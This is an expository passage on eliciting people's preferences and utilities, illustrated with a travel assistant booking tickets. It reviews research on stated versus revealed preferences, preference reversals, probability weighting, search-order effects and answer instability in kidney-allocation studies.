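A question can also ask for the strength of a preference, such as "How many times better is arriving on time than arriving late?" This question has no fixed answer because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. For the conference-goer, arriving on time and arriving late were worth 1 and 0.8 on one scale, a ratio of 1.25, and 100 and 60 on an equivalent scale, a ratio of 1.67.

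Ratios of differences avoid this problem. The assistant could ask how many times larger the improvement from missing the event to arriving late is than the improvement from arriving late to arriving on time. If the traveller answers r, then

L / (1 − L) = r, so L = r / (1 + r).

An answer of 4 gives L = 0.8, so the assistant should book the train rather than the connection with a 0.70 chance of success. It should do the same if she hesitates between 3 and 5, which puts L between 0.75 and 0.83. If she hesitates between 2 and 3, L could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.75, and the assistant can't tell which ticket is better. One answer can therefore replace several bound queries, but she has to judge the relative size of two improvements, which brings back some of the difficulty that choices avoid.

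Simulations suggest that letting people say how strongly they prefer an item could require many fewer questions than asking for binary answers. In simulations by Fageot and colleagues, graded answers with budgets of 500 to 1,500 units were about as accurate as binary answers with 5,000 to 20,000 units. But the binary version also counted each comparison as eight units instead of three, which explains part of the difference, and it made the ratings binary too. Simulated people also never struggle to find a number, and the researchers acknowledge that finer answers may be more sensitive to noise in practice.

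### Letting people explain

Language models can now interview people in ordinary language. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 388 people. Each person spent up to five minutes on one method. Some answered open-ended questions from GPT-4, such as what hobbies they enjoyed and why. Others answered its yes-or-no questions, judged examples or wrote their own description of what they wanted. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases: which articles they would like, when they would find stealing a loaf of bread acceptable, and which email addresses they would consider valid.

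Answers to open-ended questions led to better predictions than self-written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and to about equally good ones for the moral cases. They also led to better predictions than people's labels on existing articles, a method the researchers tested only in the article task. People generally found answering the model's questions less mentally demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example. However, open-ended questions outperformed the older methods more reliably than yes-or-no questions did. The researchers didn't test whether the difference between these two kinds of question was statistically significant.

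Most of the yes-or-no questions in this study weren't binary preference queries. For example, "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" concerns one topic and doesn't force a trade-off. The email task also tested people's beliefs about valid addresses more than their preferences. The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models would probably ask better questions and infer more from the answers.

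Free text reduces the number of questions by leaving more of the interpretation to the model. If the traveller says she is a guest at a short wedding ceremony, the assistant learns at once that arriving late is nearly as bad for her as missing the event, which would otherwise take several ticket choices to learn. But the assistant can't tell from her explanation whether L is 0.2 or 0.3, so if the only connection has a 0.25 chance of success, it will still have to ask which ticket she wants.

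## Do the values people state match those inferred from their choices?

A traveller who explains her values can save the assistant some questions, but only if her explanation matches how she actually decides. Suppose she says speed matters much more to her than price, but she usually picks the slow, cheap train when the assistant offers her pairs of tickets. The assistant now has two descriptions of her values that lead to different bookings.

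### Measuring the gap

Researchers ask a person for weights, a ranking or a rule, then infer weights from the same person's choices and compare the two. Suppose the traveller gives speed 3 points, price 1 and comfort 1, so speed has 60% of the total and the others have 20% each. If her choices imply 20% for speed, 70% for price and 10% for comfort, the differences add up to 100 percentage points out of a possible 200.

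Some of this gap may arise because how important price seems depends on how much the prices differ. With the weights fitted earlier, 0.05 per franc and 1.5 per hour, an hour is worth 30 francs to her. If the tickets on offer differ by up to 10 francs and 4 hours, price can shift the log-odds of her choice by up to 0.5 and time by up to 6, so price hardly seems to matter. If they differ by up to 200 francs and 1 hour, price can shift the log-odds by up to 10 and time by only 1.5, even though her values are the same. When she rates the importance of price, she has to imagine some range of prices, which may not be the range in the queries. It is safer to ask how many francs she would pay to save an hour and compare her answer with 30, although the form of a question can affect the answer.

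Even someone who described her values perfectly would show some gap between her stated weights and the weights fitted to her choices, because fitted weights are estimates. An analyst can roughly gauge how much this matters by fitting weights separately to two halves of her answers and comparing the results.

### Scores and ranks in the kidney study

Keswani and colleagues compared participants' stated values with their choices in their kidney-allocation study. Each imaginary patient had eight listed features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. After the fifth and last session, which 132 people reached, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly each feature had influenced them. They also ranked the features and could describe their strategy in words. The researchers compared these reports with each feature's influence in a model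 fitted to the participant's choices.

The people who answered repeated questions most consistently had the largest gap between their scores and the fitted influences. Keswani and colleagues think this is probably because these people relied on very few features but still named others as relevant. Less consistent people used many features and also named many, so their scores were closer to the fitted influences.

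The scoring scale could produce the same pattern, because each feature could get at most 3 points in either direction. Someone who decides almost entirely on the years of life a patient would gain might give that feature 3 points and each of the other seven 1 point, to show that they mattered slightly. Life years would then get only 30% of the total points. The cap doesn't cause this problem for people who really do use many features. Rankings avoid the problem, and they showed no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.65). Neither did the written strategies (p = 0.25). The result for scores was borderline (p = 0.05), and the four groups were probably small. If the 132 people divided up like the full sample, the smallest group had about 16 members.

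These tests also don't measure how large the gap is overall. They only compare its size across groups of participants, so if everyone's description were equally far from their choices, all three tests would show no difference.

### What people can say about their own weights

Interviews give a better idea of what people find hard to describe. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. Each person talked through three pairs of patients, then read descriptions of five ways to decide, such as following their gut or choosing the option they would regret least. Most gave their highest ratings to assigning weights to the patients' features and using if-then rules, and many picked the weights as the best description of what they had done.

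When the interviewers asked how much weight each feature got, people could say which features counted more but couldn't give precise numbers. One participant, for example, gave more weight to the chance of a successful transplant than to obesity or time on the waiting list. An ordinal ranking like this leaves most trade-offs open. If someone puts life years above waiting time, we still don't know whether they think five extra years of life outweigh eight extra years of waiting.

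Some people also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. The interviewers learned more from the reasons people gave for particular choices than from these general descriptions. But a specific case could also change someone's mind. One participant had said that a patient's expected working hours were irrelevant, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Four of the 20 changed an opinion during the interview. In such cases, the first statement may have been accurate when the person made it, even if it doesn't match the later choice.

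### Written instructions or thirteen choices

A person's description of their preferences may be good enough to predict their choices, even without exact weights. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with 267 people and real money. Participants made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. With those choices still in view, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them, and then made 13 new choices. Each participant's bonus depended on one decision, made either by the participant or by an agent, so people had a reason to choose and write carefully.

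Ellis and Huang gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 the person's first 13 choices ("revealed" preferences) and another copy the written instructions ("stated" preferences). The copy with the choices predicted 74% of the new choices correctly, and the copy with the instructions predicted 71%. A model given no information about the person predicted 65%, because some lotteries were plainly better than others.

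The instructions were therefore useful, but two choices predicted just as well if they came from the more difficult questions. Two choices from easy questions reached only 68%, because nearly everyone answers those the same way. A standard expected-utility model fitted to the same 13 choices did about as well as the language model, at 75%, so the language model wasn't what limited accuracy. GPT-5.4 gave similar overall results.

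The results differed widely between people. Choices predicted better than instructions for 46% of participants, worse for 28%, and equally well for the rest. Participants couldn't reliably tell which group they belonged to. Ellis and Huang asked them to pick the agent that should act for them, and among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it, which isn't significantly better than chance.

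### When people predict themselves well

People may do better when they describe their reaction to a particular option instead of their values in general. MovieLens, a film-recommendation website, asked its members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, analysed 551 of these guesses, from 277 members who rated the film at least a day later. The guesses correlated at 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the website's predictions and 0.59 for the best recommenders the researchers trained on members' ratings. Adding a member's guess to all the machine predictions reduced the squared error by 26%.

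Members' guesses had a smaller advantage over the trained recommenders at ranking films, which is all that a choice between two films requires. When a member later gave two films different ratings, the guesses had ranked them correctly 72% of the time, compared with 64 to 67% for the recommenders, and the difference was not statistically significant. Guesses about other films couldn't replace a guess about a given film, so members evidently knew something specific to each one, perhaps from a trailer or a friend.

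Members ignored 98.8% of the website's requests, and only about 2% of the guesses led to a usable rating, so the people in the study may know their own tastes better than most people do. The later rating was also a statement, made by the same person on the same scale, so the study shows that people can predict their later judgments, which isn't quite the same as predicting their choices. It is less likely that members just repeated their guesses. Some had rated a film years earlier and then reported it as unseen, and their guesses still had a correlation of 0.67 with the old rating.

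General descriptions can also help, especially when a system has little other data. In *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023), a language model using only written descriptions of people's tastes was competitive with rating-based methods when few ratings were available. In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (2026), Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe got their best predictions by combining text profiles of users' preferences with records of the items they had interacted with. This suggests that descriptions and behaviour each contain information the other lacks.

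### From answers to behaviour

Elicited utilities can also differ from what people do when their choices have consequences. Economists call this hypothetical bias. The usual example is a person who says they would pay a certain price but doesn't when the seller asks for the money. Friedman and Wallis's complaint about imaginary choices was an early version of this worry.

An assistant that learns from hypothetical questions can inherit the bias. Suppose the traveller's answers imply that she would pay 30 francs to save an hour, but with her own money she would pay only 20. The assistant will predict her answers to further hypothetical questions well, but it will book the wrong train whenever saving an hour costs between 20 and 30 francs. More questions of the same kind won't reveal the mistake, because the new answers will have the same bias.

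Behaviour isn't a perfect standard either. Someone who forgets to fasten a seat belt may still value their life very highly. People can also choose only from the options available to them. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the interests that 698 news readers had declared with the articles they clicked on. For 77% of them, the category they clicked on most was among their declared interests. But on average, only 23% of the categories that appeared in either a reader's declared interests or their most-clicked categories appeared in both. A short list of interests limits this figure, since someone who declares two interests and reads five categories can't score above 40%. Clicks also depend on which articles the website shows.

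Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, compared standard-gamble utilities with choices in a longer task. They asked 15 members of their lab to imagine a game with five moves and four levels. At the starting level, a player can take €30 and stay there, or take €60 with a one-in-five risk of dropping a level. The player can also give up payment for that move in return for a one-in-three chance of moving up a level, where payments are larger. At the top level, the riskier payment is €1,000. Participants said what they would do in many situations, which differed in level, moves left and money already collected.

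They also answered eight standard gambles. For sums between €10 and €2,000, they named the chance of winning €5,000, with nothing otherwise, that would be as good as getting the sum for certain. (These questions asked for a number, unlike bound queries.) Lazzati and Metelli used the answers to construct a utility function for each participant and calculated how far the participant's plan for the game fell short of the best possible plan, as measured by that function. They then repeated the calculation with the same simple functions for everyone:

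| Utility function | Average shortfall of participants' plans |
|---|---|
| Participant's own, from standard gambles | 22% |
| Square root of the money | 13% |
| Proportional to the money | 28% |
| Square of the money | 45% |

The shortfalls in the first row would have been close to zero if the gambles had captured what people wanted from the game and people had played it well, but they were not. For 12 of the 15 participants, the plans looked better under a generic square-root function than under the utilities inferred from the gambles. Those utilities did contain some information, because they fitted the plans better than a function proportional to money for ten participants and worse for only three.

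The elicited utilities may still be right, because planning five risky moves is hard and people may have failed to find the plan that their own utilities favoured. Lazzati and Metelli mention this explanation and also suspect that the square-root function happens to suit this particular game. Their measure may also favour that function, since a plan that yields half as much money as the best one falls 50% short if utility is proportional to money, but only 29% short if utility is its square root. Nobody actually played for money, so the experiment compares two kinds of hypothetical answers and can't measure hypothetical bias.

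### Why the two accounts differ

A gap could arise because people don't know their own values well, or because they know them but can't put them into words. Ellis and Huang tried to separate these explanations by having a language model write instructions based on each participant's first 13 choices. These instructions predicted 73% of the new choices, about as many as the first 13 choices themselves did. They averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the human-written instructions, and used the words "expected" and "value" more often. Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble articulating their preferences. The result shows that a text can hold the necessary information. But the model got that information from the choices, so the experiment doesn't show that participants knew it and failed to write it down.

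Showing people both their stated values and the values inferred from their choices can help explain why the two differ. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee and colleagues showed people involved in a food-donation service a rule they had written themselves and a model learned from their answers to comparisons, then asked which should represent them. A person who recognises herself in the learned model probably had trouble putting her values into words. One who rejects it may have changed her mind, or may dislike what her choices imply. The choice shows which account a person endorses, but she could endorse the more flattering one over the more accurate one.

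Social desirability, the wish to give answers that others will approve of, can also separate statements from choices. Someone may say that a criminal record should never affect medical care and still tend to choose the patient without one. Such a preference is easier to hide in a comparison, where seven other features could explain the choice. Social desirability can't be the whole explanation, since Ellis and Huang found a gap with lotteries, which give people little to be embarrassed about. Not every such gap involves pretence, either. In the kidney interviews, some people worried that they were biased towards certain features, for instance that they favoured patients with children because they were parents themselves. They hoped that an AI system would be more objective. Their statements may have expressed how they wanted to decide.

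The statement may also be accurate while the model fitted to the choices is wrong. Ten of the 20 people interviewed used thresholds or otherwise departed from a simple weight per unit. One saw little difference between losing a parent as an only child and as one of two, so she cared about whether a patient had any dependants. Suppose she says that dependants are very important, but most of her questions compare a patient who has one child with a patient who has three. If the model assigns a weight to each additional child, the fitted weight will be close to zero. An analyst might wrongly conclude that she doesn't know what she values. Fitting a second model that records only whether a patient has dependants would reveal the mistake, provided some of the questions included patients without any.

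Complicated preferences are probably also harder to describe. Ellis and Huang gave participants up to four chances to violate the independence condition of expected utility theory. Each violation was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the written instructions, but only 2.6 points for the choices. Among people with no violations, the accuracy of instructions and choices did not differ significantly. One possible reason is that people who follow expected utility theory need to explain only how much they value the prizes, while others must also explain how they treat the odds.

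Finally, a person may care about something the queries leave out. Almost everyone in the kidney interviews brought up age without prompting, but age wasn't listed for the patients they compared. No amount of data from those comparisons could produce a weight for age. Some of its influence would instead appear in the weight for life years gained, because many people treated the two as closely related. People may also fill in missing details. Two participants cared about dependants only if the children, or the patient, were young, so their choices depended on ages they had to guess.

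The traveller who says she values speed but picks slow trains may be doing the same thing. If she assumes that fast trains are so crowded she would have to stand, her choices will make her look thrifty. The assistant could test this by adding the chance of getting a seat to each ticket and asking again.

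## Does the form of the question change the utility it yields?

The travel assistant could ask the traveller to choose between two tickets, or it could ask what each ticket is worth to her. Procedure invariance is the principle that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same preference. If she says the train is worth 90 francs and the connection 70, she should take the train when someone offers her either ticket for free. Expected utility theory implies this, because the same utility function is supposed to determine both answers. People often violate the principle, and they tend to do so in the same direction.

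### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, constructed pairs of bets to test this. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets paid almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

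In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but when they did, they usually put a higher price on the riskier one, a switch called a preference reversal. For 127 of the students, this reversal occurred in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

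| People | Price they named | Stakes | Chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet but priced the safer one higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | selling | imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | buying | imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | selling | real | 56% | 11% |

(Each percentage is a share of the choices of the bet in question.)

If reversals came only from random mistakes, they should have been about equally common in both directions when people chose each bet about half the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked this with a model in which each answer reflects one true preference plus random errors, with separate error rates for choices and prices. The model couldn't reproduce the results of any of the three experiments. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain the third experiment, in which people played the bets on a roulette wheel. They answered every question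 three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not by enough. This inflates the price of a bet with a big prize. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs, supports this account. The larger the riskier bet's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more people priced the riskier bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes had no visible effect on choices. Possible losses affected choices but not prices. People chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the riskier one had the larger possible loss and 34% of the time when it had the smaller loss.

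The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed to discredit these findings as applied to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they compared people who played for real money with people who didn't. When people chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the other bet 56% of the time without real stakes and 70% of the time with them. The rate was higher with real stakes partly because people in that group chose the safer bet less often. As a share of all pairs, these reversals were about equally frequent, at 27% without real stakes and 25% with them, so real stakes didn't remove the effect. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found it among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

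Practice seems to reduce preference reversals. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Cox and Grether had people price bets in an auction that rewarded them for stating what a bet was worth to them. Reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds with feedback, people's prices mostly agreed with their choices. Random variation may still contribute to reversals, and Collins and James (2015) attribute them to both the form of the answer and noisy choice.

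### Choosing and filling in a blank

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, found a similar discrepancy in questions without gambles, so a designer who avoids asking people to price gambles may still face the problem. One question concerned two road safety programmes. The first would cost $55 million a year and leave 500 people dead in accidents, while the second would cost $12 million and leave 570 dead. About two thirds of the people who chose between them preferred the more expensive programme.

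Other people saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who wrote $40 million as the cost of the programme with 500 deaths would find it too expensive at $55 million, so she should prefer the cheaper one. By this reasoning, only 4% of this group favoured the more expensive programme.

The more expensive programme saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Most of the choices therefore implied that a life is worth more than this, while nearly all of the filled-in numbers implied that it is worth less. Tversky and colleagues explain this by proposing that people who choose give extra weight to the attribute they consider most important, here the number of deaths, while people who fill in a matching number think more about the rate of exchange between money and lives.

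A gap between stated and elicited values doesn't by itself show that the stated value is the inaccurate one. If the traveller says she would pay 20 francs to save an hour, but her choices imply 30, she may in some sense know her own mind and still answer the two questions differently.

### The certainty effect

Binary questions can also disagree with each other. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published two pairs of options that most people answer inconsistently:

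| Pair | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million for sure | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| 2 | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people choose A in the first pair and B in the second. We can set the utility of $5 million at 1 and of nothing at 0, and call the utility of $1 million v. Choosing A in the first pair means v > 0.89v + 0.10, so v is above 0.10/0.11, or about 0.91. Choosing B in the second pair means 0.10 > 0.11v, so v is below that same value. No utility function fits both answers, and together they violate the independence axiom, since the pairs differ only in whether an 89% chance of $1 million is added to both options.

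The usual explanation is the certainty effect, the extra attraction of a sure outcome. People may instead be avoiding any chance of ending up with nothing, and an experiment that separated the two motives found better evidence for the second. Either motive could distort a standard gamble, because only its sure option rules out the worst outcome. If the traveller is drawn to the late train because it is certain, she will turn down connections that she would accept on expected utility alone. The assistant will then overestimate L, the utility of arriving late.

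### How large the distortion could be

Prospect theory, a model of how people actually make risky choices, offers a way to calculate this error. It assumes that people treat a probability p as if it were a different number, its decision weight w(p). Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed this formula for gains:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median γ of 0.61 for 25 graduate students. A person with this γ gives too much weight to small chances of winning and too little to moderate and large ones. A 10% chance counts as about 19%, and a 90% chance as about 71%.

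Suppose arriving late is truly worth 0.50 to the traveller. She finds the connection as good as the train when w(p) = 0.50. To solve this, we can try p = 0.65:

- 0.65^0.61 ≈ 0.769 and 0.35^0.61 ≈ 0.527, which add up to 1.296.
- 1.296^(1/0.61) ≈ 1.530.
- 0.769/1.530 ≈ 0.50.

The traveller is therefore indifferent when the connection has about a 0.65 chance of working. An assistant that assumes expected utility takes this probability as the utility, so it records 0.65 instead of 0.50. For outcomes worth less than about 0.34, it records too low a utility, such as about 0.10 for an outcome worth 0.19.

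The mistake can lead to a choice the traveller would reject. Suppose a strike leaves her with two risky routes. One offers a 60% chance of arriving two hours late, and the other a 35% chance of arriving on time. If the route she takes fails, she misses the event. With the recorded utility, the first route is worth 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39, so the assistant prefers it to the second, which is worth 0.35. With her true utility, the first is worth only 0.30, so the second is better. She would also choose the second if she applied her own decision weights, which give about 0.24 for the first and 0.34 for the second.

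These figures assume she sees all three outcomes as gains. If she thinks of the late train as already hers, missing the event will feel like a loss. People usually dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, so she might demand an even better connection, which would raise the recorded utility further.

### Correcting the answers

An analyst who knows the weighting function can undo its effect by recording w(p) instead of p. Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2018), in *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions*, cite Bleichrodt and others, who argue that analysts should use prospect theory both to design the questions and to fit the utilities, because departures from expected utility otherwise bias the results. Gu and colleagues are sympathetic to this view, but their own curve-fitting method accepts utilities obtained under either theory.

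The correction also applies to bound queries. If the traveller prefers the train to a connection with a 0.70 chance of success, and γ is 0.61, then L is above 0.53 but not necessarily above 0.70.

But 0.61 describes a typical student in one experiment, and the traveller may be different. If she reports indifference at 0.65 and doesn't distort probabilities, L is 0.65, and the correction introduces an error of 0.15. If she distorts them more than most people, with γ = 0.5, L is about 0.41. A correction based on the average could make utilities more accurate across a large group but make hers less accurate. The assistant could estimate her own γ, but that would take more questions, and noise in her answers would affect the estimate.

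The distortion may also depend on the form of the question. When people name a price for a gamble, they typically overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones. This pattern can disappear when they choose between the gamble and a sure payment equal to its average payoff. A correction estimated from prices might therefore be wrong when applied to choices.

Another approach is to ask questions in which the distortion cancels out. Suppose the traveller compares two gambles that have the same probabilities and differ only in their outcomes. If she finds them equally good, and later finds another such pair equally good, the assistant can infer from the two pairs that two utility gaps are the same size, without knowing her decision weights. This works best for outcomes that the assistant can adjust gradually, such as minutes of delay or amounts of money. It also requires a chain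 of answers, so an early mistake affects the later ones.

Another objection is that the extra weight on certainty may not be a mistake. Allais considered the common pattern of choices reasonable, because losing a gamble is more disappointing when you could have had $1 million for sure. Similarly, the traveller might feel worse about missing a wedding if she had turned down a safe train. The outcome "missed the event after taking a risk" would then be worse for her than "missed the event", and the correction would remove something she cares about.

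### The order of the questions

A program can search for a person's point of indifference by trying probabilities in different orders. Chajewska and colleagues describe two alternatives to the halving search. Titration, the most common, lowers the probability in small steps until the person changes her answer. "Ping-pong" alternates between high and low probabilities. If she has a fixed point of indifference, both methods should find it.

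Lenert, Cher and Goldstein (1998), in *The effect of search procedures on utility elicitations*, tested this with healthy paid volunteers. The volunteers imagined living with severe anaemia and an enlarged spleen or with chronic bone pain, both effects of an inherited disorder called Gaucher's disease. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two computer programs that differed only in search order. Average utilities were 0.10 to 0.15 higher with titration than with ping-pong.

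The volunteers also answered time trade-off questions, which ask how much of their lifespan a person would give up to be healthy. The difference between this method and the standard gamble added to the effect of the search order, and together they changed the average utility of the same condition by as much as 0.28.

Titration may yield higher utilities than ping-pong because it starts with gambles that are very likely to succeed. Someone who gets uneasy as the odds worsen may stop after a few steps, which leaves the recorded utility high. In ping-pong, the same person also sees very poor odds early on, so a moderate chance may look better by comparison. The difference in averages doesn't show whether this explanation is correct.

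An error of 0.15 is large for a method that can measure a utility to within 0.01 in seven questions. It could change which ticket the traveller gets. If titration gives L = 0.75 and ping-pong gives 0.62, the assistant books the train after titration but the connection, with its 0.70 chance of success, after ping-pong. A program that chooses its questions by their value of information follows neither order, but it may inherit the bias if it starts from a database of utilities that interviewers collected by titration.

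### A test on language models

Researchers who study language models' preferences face a similar problem. *Mind the Gap*, from January 2026, examined how the replies a model is allowed to give affect how closely its "stated" and "revealed" rankings of 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, agree. The study concerns the models' own preferences, so it gives no evidence about how people answer.

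For the stated ranking, each of 24 models compared the values in the abstract, two at a time. For the revealed ranking, it chose between actions in 3,000 written dilemmas. The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. They tried three versions of the test:

- With forced choices in both parts, agreement varied widely between models.
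- When models could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, agreement rose markedly. For Llama 3.1 405B, it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7.
- When they could give those answers in the dilemmas too, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models.

The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. In the abstract comparisons, this removed many weak preferences that a forced choice would have counted as much as strong ones. In the dilemmas, some models gave so many neutral answers that the researchers had few choices left from which to rank the values. The low correlations in the last version may therefore come from a lack of data, so they don't show that the models' choices contradicted their stated values.

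The version of the test also affected whether more capable models appeared to have more consistent values. Among 16 models scored on a general capability index, more capable models showed better agreement when only the abstract comparisons allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58). With forced choices throughout, the correlation was −0.2 and not statistically significant.

### Biased measurement or constructed preferences?

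The results for people have two main interpretations. In the first, a person has a stable preference, and each form of question measures it with a bias, like a scale that always reads two kilos too high. In the second, people often have no exact preference until someone asks, and they construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. *Evidence for the rapid construction of preference during utility assessments* (1998) applies this second idea to computer programs that search for a point of indifference. If people's preferences shift during the search, the result may depend on whether the program lets them reverse earlier answers.

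The two views make different predictions about the effect of more practice or time to think. If people have a stable preference, their answers to different questions should move closer together as they notice their mistakes. Cox and Grether's auctions fit this prediction. So do some of the interviews that Lichtenstein and Slovic conducted after their third experiment. They pointed out the inconsistency to 11 people, and six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the experimenter explained how someone could exploit their inconsistency. Suppose someone prefers the safer bet but values it at $4 and the riskier one at $8. The experimenter could sell her the riskier bet for $8, swap it for the safer one and buy that back for $4. She would have lost $4 and would own neither bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

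The experimenter was pressing people to change their answers, which weakens this evidence. They could have made their answers consistent without discovering what they had wanted all along. The remaining two refused to change anything. One participant seemed to be constructing a value more than misreporting one. He explained that a bet's worth to him had changed when he priced it alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something".

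Lenert and colleagues' results also support construction. They tested their volunteers again in the second and third weeks, and the gap between the two search orders remained, with no sign that the answers were approaching a single true utility. They concluded that elicitation heavily influences utilities and may even create them. Still, the volunteers may have remembered their earlier answers, and unlike the people in the auctions, they couldn't learn from results, because their answers had no effect on their health.

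Neither view has to be right about every preference. People can have firm preferences about familiar things and only vague ones about a disease they have never had. They can also be sure that an outcome is bad without having a utility for it precise to two decimal places. If arriving late is worth about 0.2 to the wedding guest, the connection with a 0.70 chance of success is still the better ticket even if that estimate is off by 0.15 in either direction.

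The disagreement matters more for the traveller whose answers give 0.75 with one search order and 0.62 with the other. If she has a stable utility, the assistant should find out which procedure is less biased and rely on that one. If she has constructed both numbers, there may be no correct number. The assistant could then show her that the two numbers lead to different tickets and ask which ticket she wants.

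## What if people change their answers or cannot choose?

If the assistant asks the traveller about the same two tickets on Monday and Friday, she may pick the train the first time and the connection the second. She may also not want to choose at all, but if she has to pick one, her answer won't show that. Researchers have studied both problems mostly with moral questions, especially who should receive a donated kidney.

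### The same questions in ten sessions

Response instability is how often a person answers the same question differently on different occasions. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured it by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants could complete up to ten sessions of 60 questions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features rearranged so that people were less likely to recognise the questions. The analysis covered people who had answered at least half of the questions, 19 in a first experiment and 52 in a second.

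On cases where nearly everyone agreed, participants almost never changed their minds. On controversial cases, they departed from their own usual answer 10 to 18% of the time. In one of these, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant, while patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependants. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants chose A 53% of the time and, on average, departed from their own usual answer 14% of the time.

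Someone who tossed a coin on all 20 occasions would have an instability of about 41%, so these people weren't choosing at random. A single answer is still fairly weak evidence, because if a person gives her less usual answer 14% of the time, two of her answers to the same question will conflict about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

People don't seem to change their answers mainly because they rush. In the case above, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they gave an answer other than their usual one, and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. They also had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The number of differing features alone doesn't explain the changes either, since all five features differed in one of the easy cases, just as they did in the hard ones.

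People wavered most on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers and found that answers on the controversial cases were more stable when the gap between the two patients' scores was larger (a correlation of 0.43). Part of this correlation is automatic, because wavering on a case pulls its two fitted scores together. But Keswani and colleagues later found the same pattern with weights fitted only to other questions. The pattern is a problem for programs that choose which questions to ask, because they often choose close calls.

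Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second experiment, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Models fitted to a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule agreed on only 89%, because 60 answers don't determine a model exactly. Limited data could therefore explain more than half of the disagreement.

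### Four kinds of participant

The 2025 kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, which also collected the self-reported weights discussed earlier, repeated this on a larger scale. The analysis covers the 404 of the 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. The sessions were about two days apart. Each contained 60 comparisons between patients, and six cases appeared twice in every session.

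In two of the six repeated cases, seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. The other four had harder trade-offs. In one, patient A was obese and had no dependants. Patient B was of normal weight and had three dependants, but also had two convictions for serious crimes and used to have a drink every day. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20% and was lowest in the first two cases.

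Six cases can't show whether someone's general way of deciding has changed. Keswani and colleagues therefore also measured model instability, which is how much the models fitted to a person's different sessions disagree after correcting for chance. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, their stability is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation of −0.12).

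They then split the participants at the median of each measure:

| Answers to repeated cases | Models of each session | People | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with few features and came to rely on even fewer |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features and gradually used fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

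Keswani and colleagues trained a neural-network version of the Bradley–Terry model on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 0.16 higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both.

The model may still have learned the unstable group's values correctly. If someone gives her less usual answer to a question 20% of the time, even a perfect model of her values will mispredict a fifth of her answers to it. Better evidence of real change comes from models trained on one session and tested on later ones. Random lapses alone would have kept the error rate flat, but for the least stable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three out of four tests, and the fourth was borderline.

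### Reflection or fatigue?

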